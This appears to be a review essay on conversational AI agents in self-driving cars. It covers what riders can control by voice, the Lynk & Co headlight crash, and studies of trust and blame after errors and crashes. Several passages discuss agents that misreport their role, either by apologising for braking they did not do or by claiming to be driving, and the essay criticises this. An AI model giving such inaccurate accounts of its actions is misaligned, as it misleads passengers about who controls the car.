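Under Waymo's draft instructions from December 2025, the assistant had no control over the driving. *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* lists the functions it could operate, which were the cabin lights, the temperature, the fan, the music tracks and a call to rider support, but not the volume. If a rider asked it to go faster, it had to say that it could not control the vehicle's speed, and it could then offer to check the arrival time. Offering information instead of control is fair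 as long as the agent says plainly that it lacks control, as the scripted reply did.

Riders had more control over the ride than the assistant did. They could change the drop-off point in Waymo's app or press a button on the screen to pull over, and the assistant was supposed to tell them this if they said "stop here". But a rider who asked "Can I get out now?" while the car was moving towards its destination would be told only that they could get out once it had stopped there, with no mention of the button.

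The version of Gemini announced in July 2026 can also request that the car pull over, which is the only one of its functions that gives riders any power over the driving. Waymo says Gemini gives riders "more control over their ride", but its examples in that passage concern the cabin temperature and the neighbourhood. Such requests may well make riders feel more in charge.

Since an update in December 2025, Tesla owners have been able to use Grok to set a destination by voice and to add, remove or reorder stops. If Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, is on, the car then drives the route, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025). This gives owners real control over where the car goes, but the driving system still decides how to get through each junction.

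Electrek reported that Tesla's planned link between Grok and the driving software would let drivers say "turn right here" or "drop us off here". In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said only that the company was working on voice control, and Tesla had set no release date. Meanwhile, drivers could sometimes influence which turning the system took by indicating early, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* lists Grok commands from that summer's release notes, and none of them affects steering or speed.

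The Chinese carmaker Li Auto already lets people change how the car drives by speaking to its driving system, a vision-language-action model. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* says the i8, an electric SUV, can act on "pull over", "move forward 50 meters" and "speed up". On 10 September 2026, Li Auto began sending version 2.0 of the model to cars already on the road, which have nearly one million users. A software release on the same day added parking by voice through the company's smart glasses, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026).

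| Car and role of the person speaking | Destination and route | Movement of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Ojai, passenger | No | Can request a pullover |
| Tesla, supervising driver | Can set a destination and change stops | No driving commands in the summer 2026 notes |
| Li Auto i8, supervising driver | Can ask for a destination | Can tell the car to pull over, move forward or speed up |

The Li Auto driver can change the most by voice but could do all of it by hand, while the Waymo passenger can change the least and has no pedals. The passenger would gain more control from spoken commands, but the current arrangement makes more sense for safety. A supervising driver can brake if the car misinterprets a command, whereas a robotaxi passenger would have to rely on the car to detect its own mistake.

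### The case against giving the agent more power

On 25 February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co car in China used a voice command to turn off the reading lights. The car also turned off its headlights and hit a motorway guardrail, as Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reported. The road was unlit, and the owner said attempts to turn the headlights back on failed. The driver was steering, so the voice command did not affect the driving system. A similar mistake with a command about speed or direction could leave even less time to recover.

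Better speech recognition would reduce this risk but not remove it. Internet Info Agency (2026) also blamed the design of the car's electronics, which did not properly separate permission to control safety-critical functions from other permissions. A misheard request for the reading lights should never have been able to affect the headlights. Global Times reported that Lynk & Co apologised and changed the software so that drivers can turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reported that owners who tested other brands found signs of similar weaknesses.

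An agent can also hear every word correctly and still misunderstand. Waymo's draft instructions listed "stop" as one of the phrases for ending the conversation, with a scripted reply explaining which button closed it. A rider who shouted "Stop!" on seeing a cyclist might have received that reply, although under another rule the assistant was supposed to direct people with safety concerns to the pullover button. When a request was mumbled, the assistant was supposed to guess and then ask whether it had guessed correctly. That works well for music or a new destination, but in an emergency the extra question could take up all the time the passenger has.

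Even a request that the agent understands may be dangerous to carry out. A passenger late for a flight may want to go faster than the road allows, and one who wants to get out may not have seen the cycle lane beside the door. A safer design would let the agent pass on requests and the driving system refuse or delay them. The agent should then report the outcome, for example that the car will stop after the junction, because a cheerful "Sure!" followed by no change in speed would give the passenger a false sense of control.

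Requests also differ in how much harm a mistake could do. An unwanted stop on a quiet street wastes a few minutes, while unwanted acceleration could kill someone. This is a reason to let passengers ask the car to pull over before letting them ask it to go faster. The driving system would still have to choose where to stop, because stopping in a motorway lane would also be dangerous.

After the Lynk & Co crash, industry experts called for physical back-up controls for functions that affect safety. Pressing a button avoids speech recognition errors, and a passenger can do it even when too frightened to form a sentence. But a touchscreen button is little use to a blind passenger, for whom a spoken request may be the only practical way to stop the car. Adding a raised button in a fixed place alongside the voice command would give that passenger a second way.

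## Whether passengers forgive a humanlike agent's smaller errors

Most failures on an automated ride don't come close to causing a crash. The agent plays the wrong song or gives an arrival time that is off by twenty minutes. The car stops for a plastic bag or drives slowly because a sensor is dirty. Different systems cause these failures, though to a passenger they all look like the car's mistakes. A misheard request is the agent's error, while a needless stop or a sensor fault is the driving system's. Wrong information can come from either. If the agent mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, it may have invented one or be repeating a false detection by the driving system.

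A humanlike agent can make it harder for passengers to tell which part of the car caused an error. If the agent says "Sorry, I stopped too soon", it accepts responsibility for braking that it probably had no part in. Passengers may then get annoyed with the agent because of the driving, or judge the driving less harshly because they like the agent.

### Why human likeness might soften a failure

People expect other people to make mistakes. A friend who takes a wrong turn was probably just inattentive for a moment and will probably get it right next time. A machine's mistake looks more like a defect that will recur until somebody fixes it. If a name and a voice lead passengers to judge an agent as they would judge a person, they should lose less trust in it after one error.

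People also give the benefit of the doubt to those they get on with. After ten minutes of pleasant conversation, a passenger might blame road noise if the agent misheard an address, while someone using a terse command system would blame the software. This applies the social argument for humanlike agents to failures, and it works only if the conversation created some goodwill.

Apologies are a third way for an agent to gain forgiveness. Between people, an apology conveys regret and an intention to do better, which an error code does not. But the listener has to believe that the speaker can improve, and a passenger who thinks the software can't change has little reason to accept its promise to do better. *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* examines this belief in an experiment that combined two views of AI, as able to improve or as fixed, with two kinds of apology, in which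 the agent blamed either itself or something else.

### Why it might make the failure worse

The cues that make an agent likeable also raise passengers' expectations. Passengers expect an agent that jokes fluently to understand a street name, so they are more disappointed when it gets the name wrong than when a system that sounds like an old satnav makes the same mistake.

The best-known evidence for this comes from customer-service chatbots. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analysed records from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. When customers began the chat angry, a more humanlike chatbot lowered their satisfaction, their opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it. Customers who were not angry showed no such effect. Crolic and colleagues attribute the damage to customers' inflated expectations of what the chatbot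 could do.

This finding applies much better to a passenger who asks the agent for help after ten minutes stuck behind a delivery van than to one who gets in calm and hears the wrong song. The stuck passenger is in much the same position as an angry customer, but can't close the chat window and phone a competitor, which could make the frustration worse. However, Crolic and colleagues measured satisfaction and attitudes to a company, and a person can be furious with an agent without thinking that the car drives badly. Their results are a reason to expect more irritation with a chatty agent after something has gone wrong, but they provide little evidence about trust in the driving system.

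A second argument against forgiveness is about responsibility. Waytz and colleagues argued that people give more credit to an agent that seems able to plan, and the same reasoning suggests that people would also blame it more when it fails. For example, a driver sent down a closed road might think that a companion that seemed to know the area should have checked, but see the same mistake by a satnav as a simple error.

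Some failures also look deliberate. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes from deliberate choices in comparing how trust recovers with human and robot partners. The distinction matters for in-car agents because they often refuse requests. An agent that cannot control the car's speed has to refuse a request to speed up, but if it talks like a person, the refusal can sound like unwillingness. *Exploring human-SAV interaction using LLMs* (2025) collected users' comments on talking shared automated vehicles. One user complained that the vehicle with the engaging, friendly style "always refuse my request". Twenty-five people mentioned whether a vehicle met their needs, while 12 praised humanlike behaviour. The comments were not specifically about failures, but they suggest that a warm manner does little to make up for not doing what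 the passenger asked.

### Human likeness may not survive the failure

Both sets of arguments assume that passengers still see the agent as humanlike after it has failed. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) describes a long-term study by Cho and colleagues in which many owners of voice assistants at first treated them as humanlike, then gradually stopped as the assistants fell short of expectations. If this happens in cars, any forgiveness that depends on human likeness will cover only the first few errors. Car owners, who use the same agent every day, would show less of it than people trying a robotaxi for the first time.

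*How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) reviews experiments on flawed robots with contradictory results. In one, participants who worked with a flawed robot performed worse but rated it as more humanlike than other participants rated theirs. In another, people rated faulty robots as the least humanlike, yet the faults did not change how far they trusted the robots in practice. A third found no effect on human likeness. A clumsy gesture may seem endearing in a robot, but an agent in a car seems closer to a voice assistant, which is just not working if it repeatedly fails to set a timer.

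### How trust can end higher and still have fallen further

Suppose passengers rate their trust from 0 to 100 before and after the agent gives them a wrong drop-off point. The figures below are invented.

| Agent | Before | After | Points lost | Share of trust lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike agent | 70 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Plain voice | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% |

Trust in the humanlike agent ended five points higher, but it had fallen further, both in points and as a share of its starting level, so the agent's passengers were less forgiving.

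For a taxi company, the level of trust after an error may matter more than how far it fell. If people stop booking once their trust drops below 48, the company keeps its passengers after one error with the humanlike agent but loses them with the plain voice. That advantage disappears if errors are frequent, because the humanlike agent loses more trust with each one. If every error lowers trust by as much as the first and trust doesn't recover in between, trust in both agents is 30 after a second error. After a third, it is 10 for the humanlike agent and 15 for the plain voice.

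### *Almost Human* and its replication

The main evidence that human likeness reduces the fall in trust is *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, none of which involved driving, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. De Visser and colleagues wanted to know whether people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another or respond to machines differently, and thought the answer might depend on how humanlike the machine was.

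Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, which is trust resilience in the strict sense. The effect was larger when people faced more uncertainty. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when they also tried to repair trust as a person would.

The second result could matter in a driverless taxi, where passengers often can't tell whether a stop was a mistake. The third weakens the case for installing a robot head. If passengers trust a plain computer that behaves considerately after an error about as much as they trust an avatar, carmakers could get most of the benefit from a few well-chosen sentences.

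These results may not fully apply to cars. A passenger can't ignore a car that has stopped at a green light the way people in the experiments could ignore the advice. The advice also got worse gradually, whereas a needless stop is sudden. Finally, the adviser itself made the errors. The experiments are therefore most relevant to an agent that gives wrong directions or misreports the traffic, and much less relevant to faults in a separate driving system.

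*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* replicated the experiment with a different task and found little to support the original result. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, received an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. Everyone worked with four agents (a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer), whose recommendations went from always right to always wrong in four steps. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

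This doesn't refute *Almost Human*. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each person saw only about six from each agent at each level of reliability. Seeing one agent make mistakes may also have made people suspicious of the next. But the protective effect disappeared when people learned vocabulary instead, so it is not something to rely on in a car. One positive set of experiments and one mostly negative replication, neither involving a vehicle, leave open whether human likeness makes people forgive small errors.

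### What an apology adds

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found that robots' attempts to repair trust had inconsistent effects and that there was little theory to predict when they would work.

*What Makes an Apology More Effective?* (Lu, Konishi and colleagues, 2022), the largest experiment set in cars, surveyed 1,074 American drivers about navigation errors. Toyota funded the work. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their trust in the navigation system they used most. They then imagined it making three errors and saw an apology on a mock-up of the screen after each one. The wording of the apology for a given error was always the same, but some participants saw the text alone, some saw it with an apologetic emoji, and some with an apologetic cartoon car. Finally, participants rated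 how much they would trust the system next time. A person was driving in all three scenarios, so the errors were in the system's information, not in automated driving.

| Imagined error | Average fall in trust (points) |
|---|---|
| A detour for no apparent reason causes a five-minute delay | 20.3 |
| Inaccurate traffic information makes the driver late for work | 24.2 |
| A wrong destination leaves the driver stranded in the mountains | 31.3 |

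The form of the apology made no significant difference to these falls in trust. About 350 people saw each version of each scenario, so a difference of five or six points would probably have shown up, which suggests that a sad face had little effect on trust. The form of the apology affected mood slightly, and only in the mountain scenario, where people who saw the cartoon car felt a little less bad afterwards than those who saw the emoji (−1.5 compared with −2.0 on a scale from −5 to 5). Neither group differed significantly from those who saw only text.

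However, all three groups in Lu and colleagues' study received an apology, which is a human cue, so the study compared a machine that apologized with one that apologized and also had a face. The result fits the finding in *Almost Human* that the differences between agents mostly disappear once all of them try to repair trust.

The experiment can't show whether apologising helped, because every participant received an apology. A fall of 24 points could mean that the error took away 40 points and the apology restored 16, or that the error took away 15 and the apology annoyed people enough to take away another 9. Some participants' comments make the second possibility plausible. One thought the apologetic traffic message would be more upsetting than no message, and wanted the system just to correct the arrival time. Another, who was imagining being stranded in the mountains, wrote that "Seeing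 a sad car is even more annoying". A third objected to an apology from a paid-for device because "It makes me feel like I hurt its feelings". This problem is peculiar to humanlike agents, since the passenger who suffered the error ends up feeling responsible for the agent's mood. Other people liked the same cues, including one who reported feeling better "when the device is humanized with a face".

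Trust fell most among people over 60, who lost 37.8 points in the mountain scenario, compared with 27.7 for those under 30. More conscientious people also lost more trust, especially after serious errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the apologies worked less well for them. But conscientious participants had also trusted their navigation systems more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose, like the passengers with the humanlike agent in the invented example. People who felt less upset after an error lost less trust (correlations of 0.25 to 0.33). This might be a reason to calm passengers down first, although people who cared less about the error would also be less upset by it.

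### Who should take the blame

An agent that apologizes can accept the blame or place it elsewhere. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Buchholz and colleagues in which people found an agent more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and another by Jensen and colleagues in which a system seemed less trustworthy when it blamed its developers. They also cite Quinn's finding that apologies repaired trust after failures of competence but damaged it further after failures of integrity. Mishearing a street name is a failure of competence, but telling a passenger that the road is clear without having checked is closer to a failure of integrity. Apologizing for that may only confirm that the agent claimed to know something it didn't.

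These findings create a problem for an agent that is separate from the driving system. When it mishears a request, it can truthfully say that it made the mistake. When the car stops for a plastic bag, "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" might restore the most trust, but it would be false because the agent wasn't driving. "The driving system made an error" may be true, but it could sound like an employee blaming a colleague, and an agent without driving data can't know that the stop was an error. The agent could say that it is sorry about the jolt and doesn't know the cause. This would acknowledge the passenger's discomfort without implying that the agent was driving, although nobody seems to have tested how much trust it restores.

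### When the driving system is what failed

Trust in a driving system can recover without an apology. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that takeovers and malfunctions in a highly automated car lowered trust, but that it recovered as people continued to drive without errors. Clear information beforehand, including about the system's limits, could prevent the drop altogether.

This recovery can mislead studies of apologies. If an agent apologises for a needless stop and the car then drives perfectly for five minutes, trust will probably rise, and researchers may credit the apology for an increase that the driving caused. A comparison group that experiences the same stop and hears nothing would show how much the apology contributed. The result also suggests that a carmaker worried about needless stops might do better to warn passengers about them at the start than to write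 a charming apology, whatever kind of voice delivers the warning.

Emotions still influence how people react to faults in the driving. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people recordings of real automated cars. In one, the car drove flawlessly. In the other, it couldn't get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from its remote support team and disengaged without a clear explanation. The experiment didn't include a humanlike agent. The errors lowered trust partly by making people less confident, more hostile and more anxious. Loneliness explained no significant part of the effect.

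If the same holds for passengers in a moving car, an agent could protect trust by calming their anger or fear, but keeping them company would not be enough. Some passengers in the Nottingham simulator said that talking to AutoCAB put them at ease during a simulated sensor failure. An agent might do this by explaining the delay, which a plain voice could also do. Cheerful small talk seems less likely to calm a hostile passenger whose taxi is blocking a junction, and the chatbot findings suggest that it could make them more hostile.

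### Chinese and German users, and other comparisons

Nearly all this evidence comes from single-country studies, but carmakers sell the same agents in many countries. Hardin points to strong cultural differences in what people want from in-car agents, citing work that includes two 2025 papers about performance and failure. *Examining Cross-Cultural Differences in Intelligent Vehicle Agents*, by Lan, Cai and colleagues, compares ways for an in-vehicle agent to repair the damage after it fails. It addresses forgiveness in cars more directly than *Almost Human* or the chatbot research, because the agent is in a vehicle and the failure is its own.

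Culture could affect whether people hear "I'm sorry" as an admission of fault or as a courtesy to someone who has been inconvenienced. Listeners who hear an admission may conclude that the agent is incompetent, while those who hear a courtesy may think it rude to leave it out. Zhang and Lee (2025) compared Americans and South Koreans using three types of robot failure and four responses: an apology that accepted the blame, an apology that placed it elsewhere, a denial and no repair. The no-repair condition makes it possible to test whether an apology works better than silence in each country, which the navigation survey could not do even for one country.

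Sogemeier, Naujoks and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese and German users of in-vehicle voice assistants and found that both an assistant's performance and its visual appearance affected the user experience. Forgiveness would mean that an attractive avatar raises ratings more when the assistant performs badly than when it performs well, and disappointment would mean that it raises them less. Finding that performance and appearance each matter doesn't show forgiveness, because an avatar that adds one point to the ratings of both a competent and an error-prone assistant leaves the penalty for errors unchanged. User experience is also broader than trust, since people can enjoy an assistant that they wouldn't rely on for directions.

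Differences between the two countries could also reflect experience. Chinese drivers may be more likely than German drivers to have used a talking head on the dashboard, such as NIO's NOMI. They may have learned which requests such an agent gets wrong and so be less disappointed by its errors, even if they are no more forgiving by temperament. Comparing new and long-time owners of cars with these agents within China would help separate the two explanations.

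## Trust and blame after a crash

Waytz and colleagues (2014) found that people blamed a self-driving car less for a collision with another driver when the car had a name and a voice. In *“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (2024), Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues tested humanlike assistants in a different kind of crash and found few of the benefits they had predicted.

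### A pedestrian in front of a bus

Participants in three online experiments watched an animation showing the view from the driving seat of a highly automated car. In the basic version, which lasts about 100 seconds, the car follows a bus into a town at 30 miles per hour. The bus pulls in at a stop, and the car waits behind it for five seconds before starting to overtake. As the car draws level with the front of the bus, a pedestrian breaches the British Highway Code by stepping into its path. The animation freezes before the impact, and participants read in a caption that the car could not stop in time and that the pedestrian has minor injuries.

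The car's assistant, AVIA, either had no body or was a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Lee and colleagues had used. The robot appeared in a box in the corner of the screen, as if it were on the dashboard, and turned its head towards the viewer to speak. AVIA's speech was conversational ("I am looking for opportunities to overtake"), informational (much the same message, but about "the vehicle" instead of "I") or absent. Each participant saw one of the six combinations of body and speech, and every speaking version had the same synthetic voice.

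After the crash, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the car's driving system to operate safely in future. They also completed the Jian questionnaire and the Situational Trust Scale, and rated how much the driving system and the pedestrian were each to blame.

### What the robot and the speech changed

In Experiment 1, which had 296 participants, the robot made no significant difference to blame or to any of the three measures of trust. But people blamed the car less when the assistant used informational speech than when it was silent (p = .002). Wallbridge and colleagues say in their discussion that informational speech also led to less blame than conversational speech, but in their results they report a significant difference only from silence. On the single trust question, trust was higher with informational speech than with silence, but the difference was not quite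 significant (p = .052).

Some participants complained that the system seemed to be constantly looking for a chance to overtake. The assistant had accurately reported the car's plans, which made the car sound impatient. Information can therefore damage trust when it reveals a plan that passengers dislike.

Experiment 2, with 199 people, used a more cautious script. Until the bus had stopped, the assistant now said that it was *not* looking for opportunities to overtake. People trusted the car more with the robot than with the voice alone on the single question (p = .027), but not on either questionnaire. Most of the difference came from conversational speech, where the trust score was about 18 points higher with the robot. People also thought the car was less risky with the robot. One significant result from three measures of trust is weak evidence, especially as the robot had made no difference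 in the larger first experiment.

The results of Experiment 2 include an effect on blame, although the abstract reports none. Participants blamed the car more when it had a silent robot, almost 80 out of 100, than when the robot spoke in either style or when the car was silent and had no robot. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that a silent robot looks like a technical failure, which people may then connect with the crash. If so, a passenger who mutes a dashboard robot could trust the car less than one who never had a robot. However, the silent robot did not stand out in the other two experiments.

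Experiment 3 gave its 192 participants time to build up trust before the crash. The car overtook a stopped bus safely, waited behind the next one because of oncoming traffic and pedestrians, and then did both again. In the fifth event, it hit the pedestrian. Participants completed the Jian questionnaire after every event, so the experiment could measure how far trust in the car fell as well as its final level.

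With every assistant, trust rose after each safe manoeuvre and fell sharply after the crash. Perceived risk, which had mostly been below 20 out of 100, jumped by 46 points. After the crash, neither the robot nor the style of speech significantly affected blame or any measure of trust.

The abstract omits one difference in the size of the fall. Trust dropped 13 points further with the conversational robot than with the conversational voice (p = .01). In the terms used earlier for smaller errors, the more humanlike agent had less trust resilience. Yet the conversational robot had done best in Experiment 2. The four safe manoeuvres may have raised expectations of the robot, making the crash more disappointing. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because both results compare groups of only about 32 people.

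| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 296 | 199 | 192 |
| Main change | Assistant keeps looking for chances to overtake | More cautious speech | Four safe manoeuvres before the crash |
| Robot's effect on trust after the crash | None on three measures | Higher on one of three | None on three measures |
| Blame on the car | Lower with informational speech than with silence | Higher with a silent robot | No differences |
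| General trust in self-driving cars, before and after | 37 to 29 | 37 to 28 | 33 to 27 |
| Likelihood of using one, before and after | 37 to 26 | 37 to 26 | 33 to 22 |

The last two rows show how people felt about self-driving cars in general, and no version of the assistant made a significant difference to either. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that the safe manoeuvres before the crash may have softened the loss of general trust in Experiment 3, which was about six points instead of nine. But people's stated likelihood of using such a car fell by about 11 points in every experiment, including Experiment 3.

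### Expecting the car to prevent the crash

Wallbridge and colleagues explain their results with their AV capability hypothesis, which holds that blame depends on what people think a self-driving car should be able to do. The hypothesis comes from the group's earlier paper, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2024), which compared identical accidents involving human drivers and self-driving cars. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the self-driving car more and trusted it less. These five were sudden events, such as a tree falling into the road, in which people expect a machine to react fast enough to avoid a crash.

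In the sixth scenario, which involved a stopped bus, people blamed the human driver more. An experienced driver knows that passengers may be about to cross near a stopped bus, so a person should have known not to overtake. People seem to expect less of this intuition from a car. One participant in Experiment 3 described how drivers allow for children running out from a school bus, then asked how anyone could program that intuition into a car.

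A humanlike assistant could raise these expectations. AVIA described the road and the car's plans as they unfolded, so participants may have assumed it could also step in when a pedestrian appeared. Wallbridge and colleagues say it had no more connection to the controls than a satnav does. Yet one participant found it "disconcerting when the AV took its eyes off the road" as the robot turned to speak, despite knowing that the robot's eyes weren't sensing the road.

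Participants had good reason to confuse the assistant with the driving system. The researchers scripted the assistant to say "I am looking for opportunities to overtake," so it claimed to be driving, which is the misrepresentation Hardin warns about. An assistant that distinguished itself from the driving system might have raised expectations less.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments provide little direct support for it. If the robot raised expectations, people should have rated it as more competent than the voice before the crash. In Experiment 3, the conversational robot was only about five points ahead after the fourth manoeuvre and about seven points behind after the crash, and neither difference was significant. Nobody asked participants whether they thought the assistant could brake or steer. Asking that before the crash, and checking whether the answers predicted how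 far trust fell, would be a much better test.

Wallbridge and colleagues also propose turning the robot away from the road, so that it looks less like a driver, or using a "weak robot", which openly depends on people for help. If such a robot reduced trust less than the Nao did, inflated expectations would be a more convincing explanation.

The experiments have other limits. Participants watched videos at home with a small robot in one corner, and earlier research suggests that robots have more influence when they are physically present. Nobody felt the car brake or feared being hurt. The researchers used only one robot, whose childlike appearance may suggest innocence or incompetence and whose arms and legs may suggest that it can operate the car. All the participants were in the UK. The findings are good evidence against assuming that any humanlike assistant will protect trust, but they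 can't rule out a benefit from a familiar agent in a car someone uses every day.

### Why Iris received less blame

| | Iris experiment (2014) | Bus experiments (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's role | Sat in a driving simulator and turned on the automation | Watched an online video |
| Crash | Another vehicle hits the participant's car | The participant's car hits a pedestrian |
| Human cues | Name, gender and recorded human voice | Robot body and first-person speech |
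| Compared with | The experimenter reading much the same script | A voice without a body, informational speech, or silence |
| Who received the blame ratings | Car, designers and company, including punishment | Driving system and pedestrian |
| Result | Less blame with human cues (p = .03) | No consistent effect of human cues |

The bus experiments differed from the Iris experiment in almost every respect, so they are not a failed replication of it. They were also larger, and each of the three had a better than 80% chance of detecting a reduction in blame as large as the one Iris's human cues produced. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain why they found no effect.

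The difference between the crashes may matter more. Another vehicle struck Iris, so it was easy to see the car as a victim. In the bus experiments, the car struck a pedestrian, who was far more vulnerable. Although the pedestrian had broken the rules, participants on average gave the car at least as much blame as the pedestrian, often more than 60 out of 100. Many evidently thought the car should have waited or found a way to stop.

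The work by Zhang and colleagues suggests another reason. If human cues lead people to judge a car as they would a human driver, the effect on blame should depend on how harshly they would judge a human in that situation. People blame human drivers more than self-driving cars for the bus accident, so a humanlike assistant might be expected to increase blame there. It didn't do so consistently, but using this accident may have made a reduction in blame harder to find.

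The type of human likeness also differed. Iris was the car itself, while AVIA was an assistant that talked as if it were driving. In the bus experiments, blame did not reliably differ between conversational and informational speech, which is the closest equivalent to comparing Iris with the plain self-driving car.

Differences in how blame was measured may also have affected the results. The Iris experiment averaged six ratings, which is usually less noisy than using one, and a friendly voice might change people's wish to punish without changing their judgement of responsibility. To find out which difference explains the results, researchers would have to put Iris and a plain car through both kinds of crash and ask the same questions after each.

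In both studies someone else caused the crash, so neither shows whether people would forgive a humanlike car for its own mistake.

### When the car is at fault

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, even though they took the difficulty of the situation into account for both. This was so even though some situations could be harder for a car and others for a person. A humanlike agent might therefore reduce the blame placed on a car by leading people to judge it more as they would a human driver.

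In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) described unavoidable accidents in which either the person in the car or one or more pedestrians had to die, and asked people how morally justifiable the choice was. People considered every choice more justifiable when a human driver made it than when a self-driving car did. Calling the car "Alina" and describing it as having a mind narrowed this gap but didn't close it. However, these cars chose deliberately between two terrible outcomes, and someone who accepts such a choice may still be unforgiving if the car fails to see a cyclist.

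*From Cute to Incompetent* (Messer, Pape and Lukas, 2024) describes experiments in which participants read a newspaper report of a collision that left a cyclist with minor injuries. The report did not establish whose fault the collision was. An accompanying picture showed the car with either an ordinary front or a childlike one, with large headlights as eyes and a small grille as a mouth. Messer and colleagues conclude that a childlike face reduces the responsibility people assign to a partly automated car but backfires on a fully automated one.

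Their second study, with 146 people, does not support the claim that a childlike face backfires in fully automated cars. On a seven-point scale, people rated the childlike car's responsibility at 3.47 when it was partly automated and 6.00 when it was fully automated. The average for all fully automated cars was 6.37, so the ordinary-looking ones must have scored higher, at about 6.7 if the groups were similar in size. The childlike face therefore still reduced the car's responsibility, but by much less than in partly automated cars. In the first study, the estimates imply that the face added about 0.2 points for fully automated cars, too little to count as a clear backfire.

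The third study is more useful because it measured how capable the car seemed. A childlike face made a fully automated car seem less capable, and people assigned more responsibility to cars that seemed less capable. This fits Waytz and colleagues' argument that people blame a car less when it seems competent. It also suggests that human likeness can increase or reduce blame, depending on what sort of human the car resembles. The study tested a face on the bonnet rather than a talking agent, but an agent with a child's voice or body could also seem less capable and be blamed more.

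Research outside cars gives more reason to expect that people will put extra blame on a humanlike machine for its own failures. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) cites an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one when a task went wrong. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, tested the role of a perceived mind more directly, using cases in which an AI system had clearly done wrong. In one case, the system had put high-status people first for vaccines. Some participants read only that a university had developed it, while others read that it was called Tay and was a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked coffee. Participants blamed Tay more (3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36), although they trusted the two versions about equally.

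These studies suggest that perceiving a mind in a machine can lead people to blame it less when someone else is at fault and more when the machine is. But the evidence comes from very different situations, and Alina doesn't fit the pattern neatly. A direct test would have a talking car run a red light for no good reason and compare a humanlike agent with a plain voice that gives the same information. The experimenters would need to measure the fall in trust as well as blame.

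### The manufacturer, the owner and other road users

If people blame a humanlike agent, they might blame the company behind it less, which psychologists call scapegoating. Joo tested this with an AI video system that had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI and the people and organisations involved. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%.

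This apparent benefit to the company may depend on the method. When shares of blame have to add up to 100%, blaming the AI more means blaming someone else less. In the experiment with Tay, participants could assign any amount of blame to each party, and the company's blame was slightly, but not significantly, higher with the humanlike AI. The evidence that a humanlike AI shields companies from blame is therefore weak, and even the humanlike AI received much less blame than the company.

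In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) asked people to assign blame for accidents such as a factory machine driving a metal rod into a worker's shoulder. People blamed the machine more if the description called it an "autonomous robot", but they blamed the manager responsible for safety just as much either way.

Waytz reported in Slate (2014) that participants in the Iris experiment assigned less blame and punishment to the engineer and the company as well as to the car. The six ratings were closely related, so participants who judged the car harshly tended to judge the company harshly too. Wallbridge and colleagues did not ask about the manufacturer, so their experiments can't show whether a robot would reduce blame on the manufacturer after a pedestrian is injured.

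Automation probably affects the manufacturer's share of the blame more than an agent's personality does. In Messer and colleagues' first study, people held the manufacturer more responsible and the occupant less responsible when the car was fully automated. The childlike face had no significant effect on how responsible they held the manufacturer. Dawtry and Callan cite similar work by Li and colleagues, in which automation increased blame most for the manufacturer and the government.

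An owner's share of the blame depends on how much of the driving they have handed over to the car. McManus and Rutchick (2019) found that changing a self-driving car's features affected how responsible people considered its purchaser for a deadly crash. Drivers who supervise the car fare worse. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes experiments in which a human and a machine shared control and neither braked for a pedestrian. People were more likely to blame the human, whether the human was the main driver or was only there to correct the machine. A supervising driver who relaxes because of a reassuring agent could therefore get most of the blame for a mistake that the driver and the car both made.

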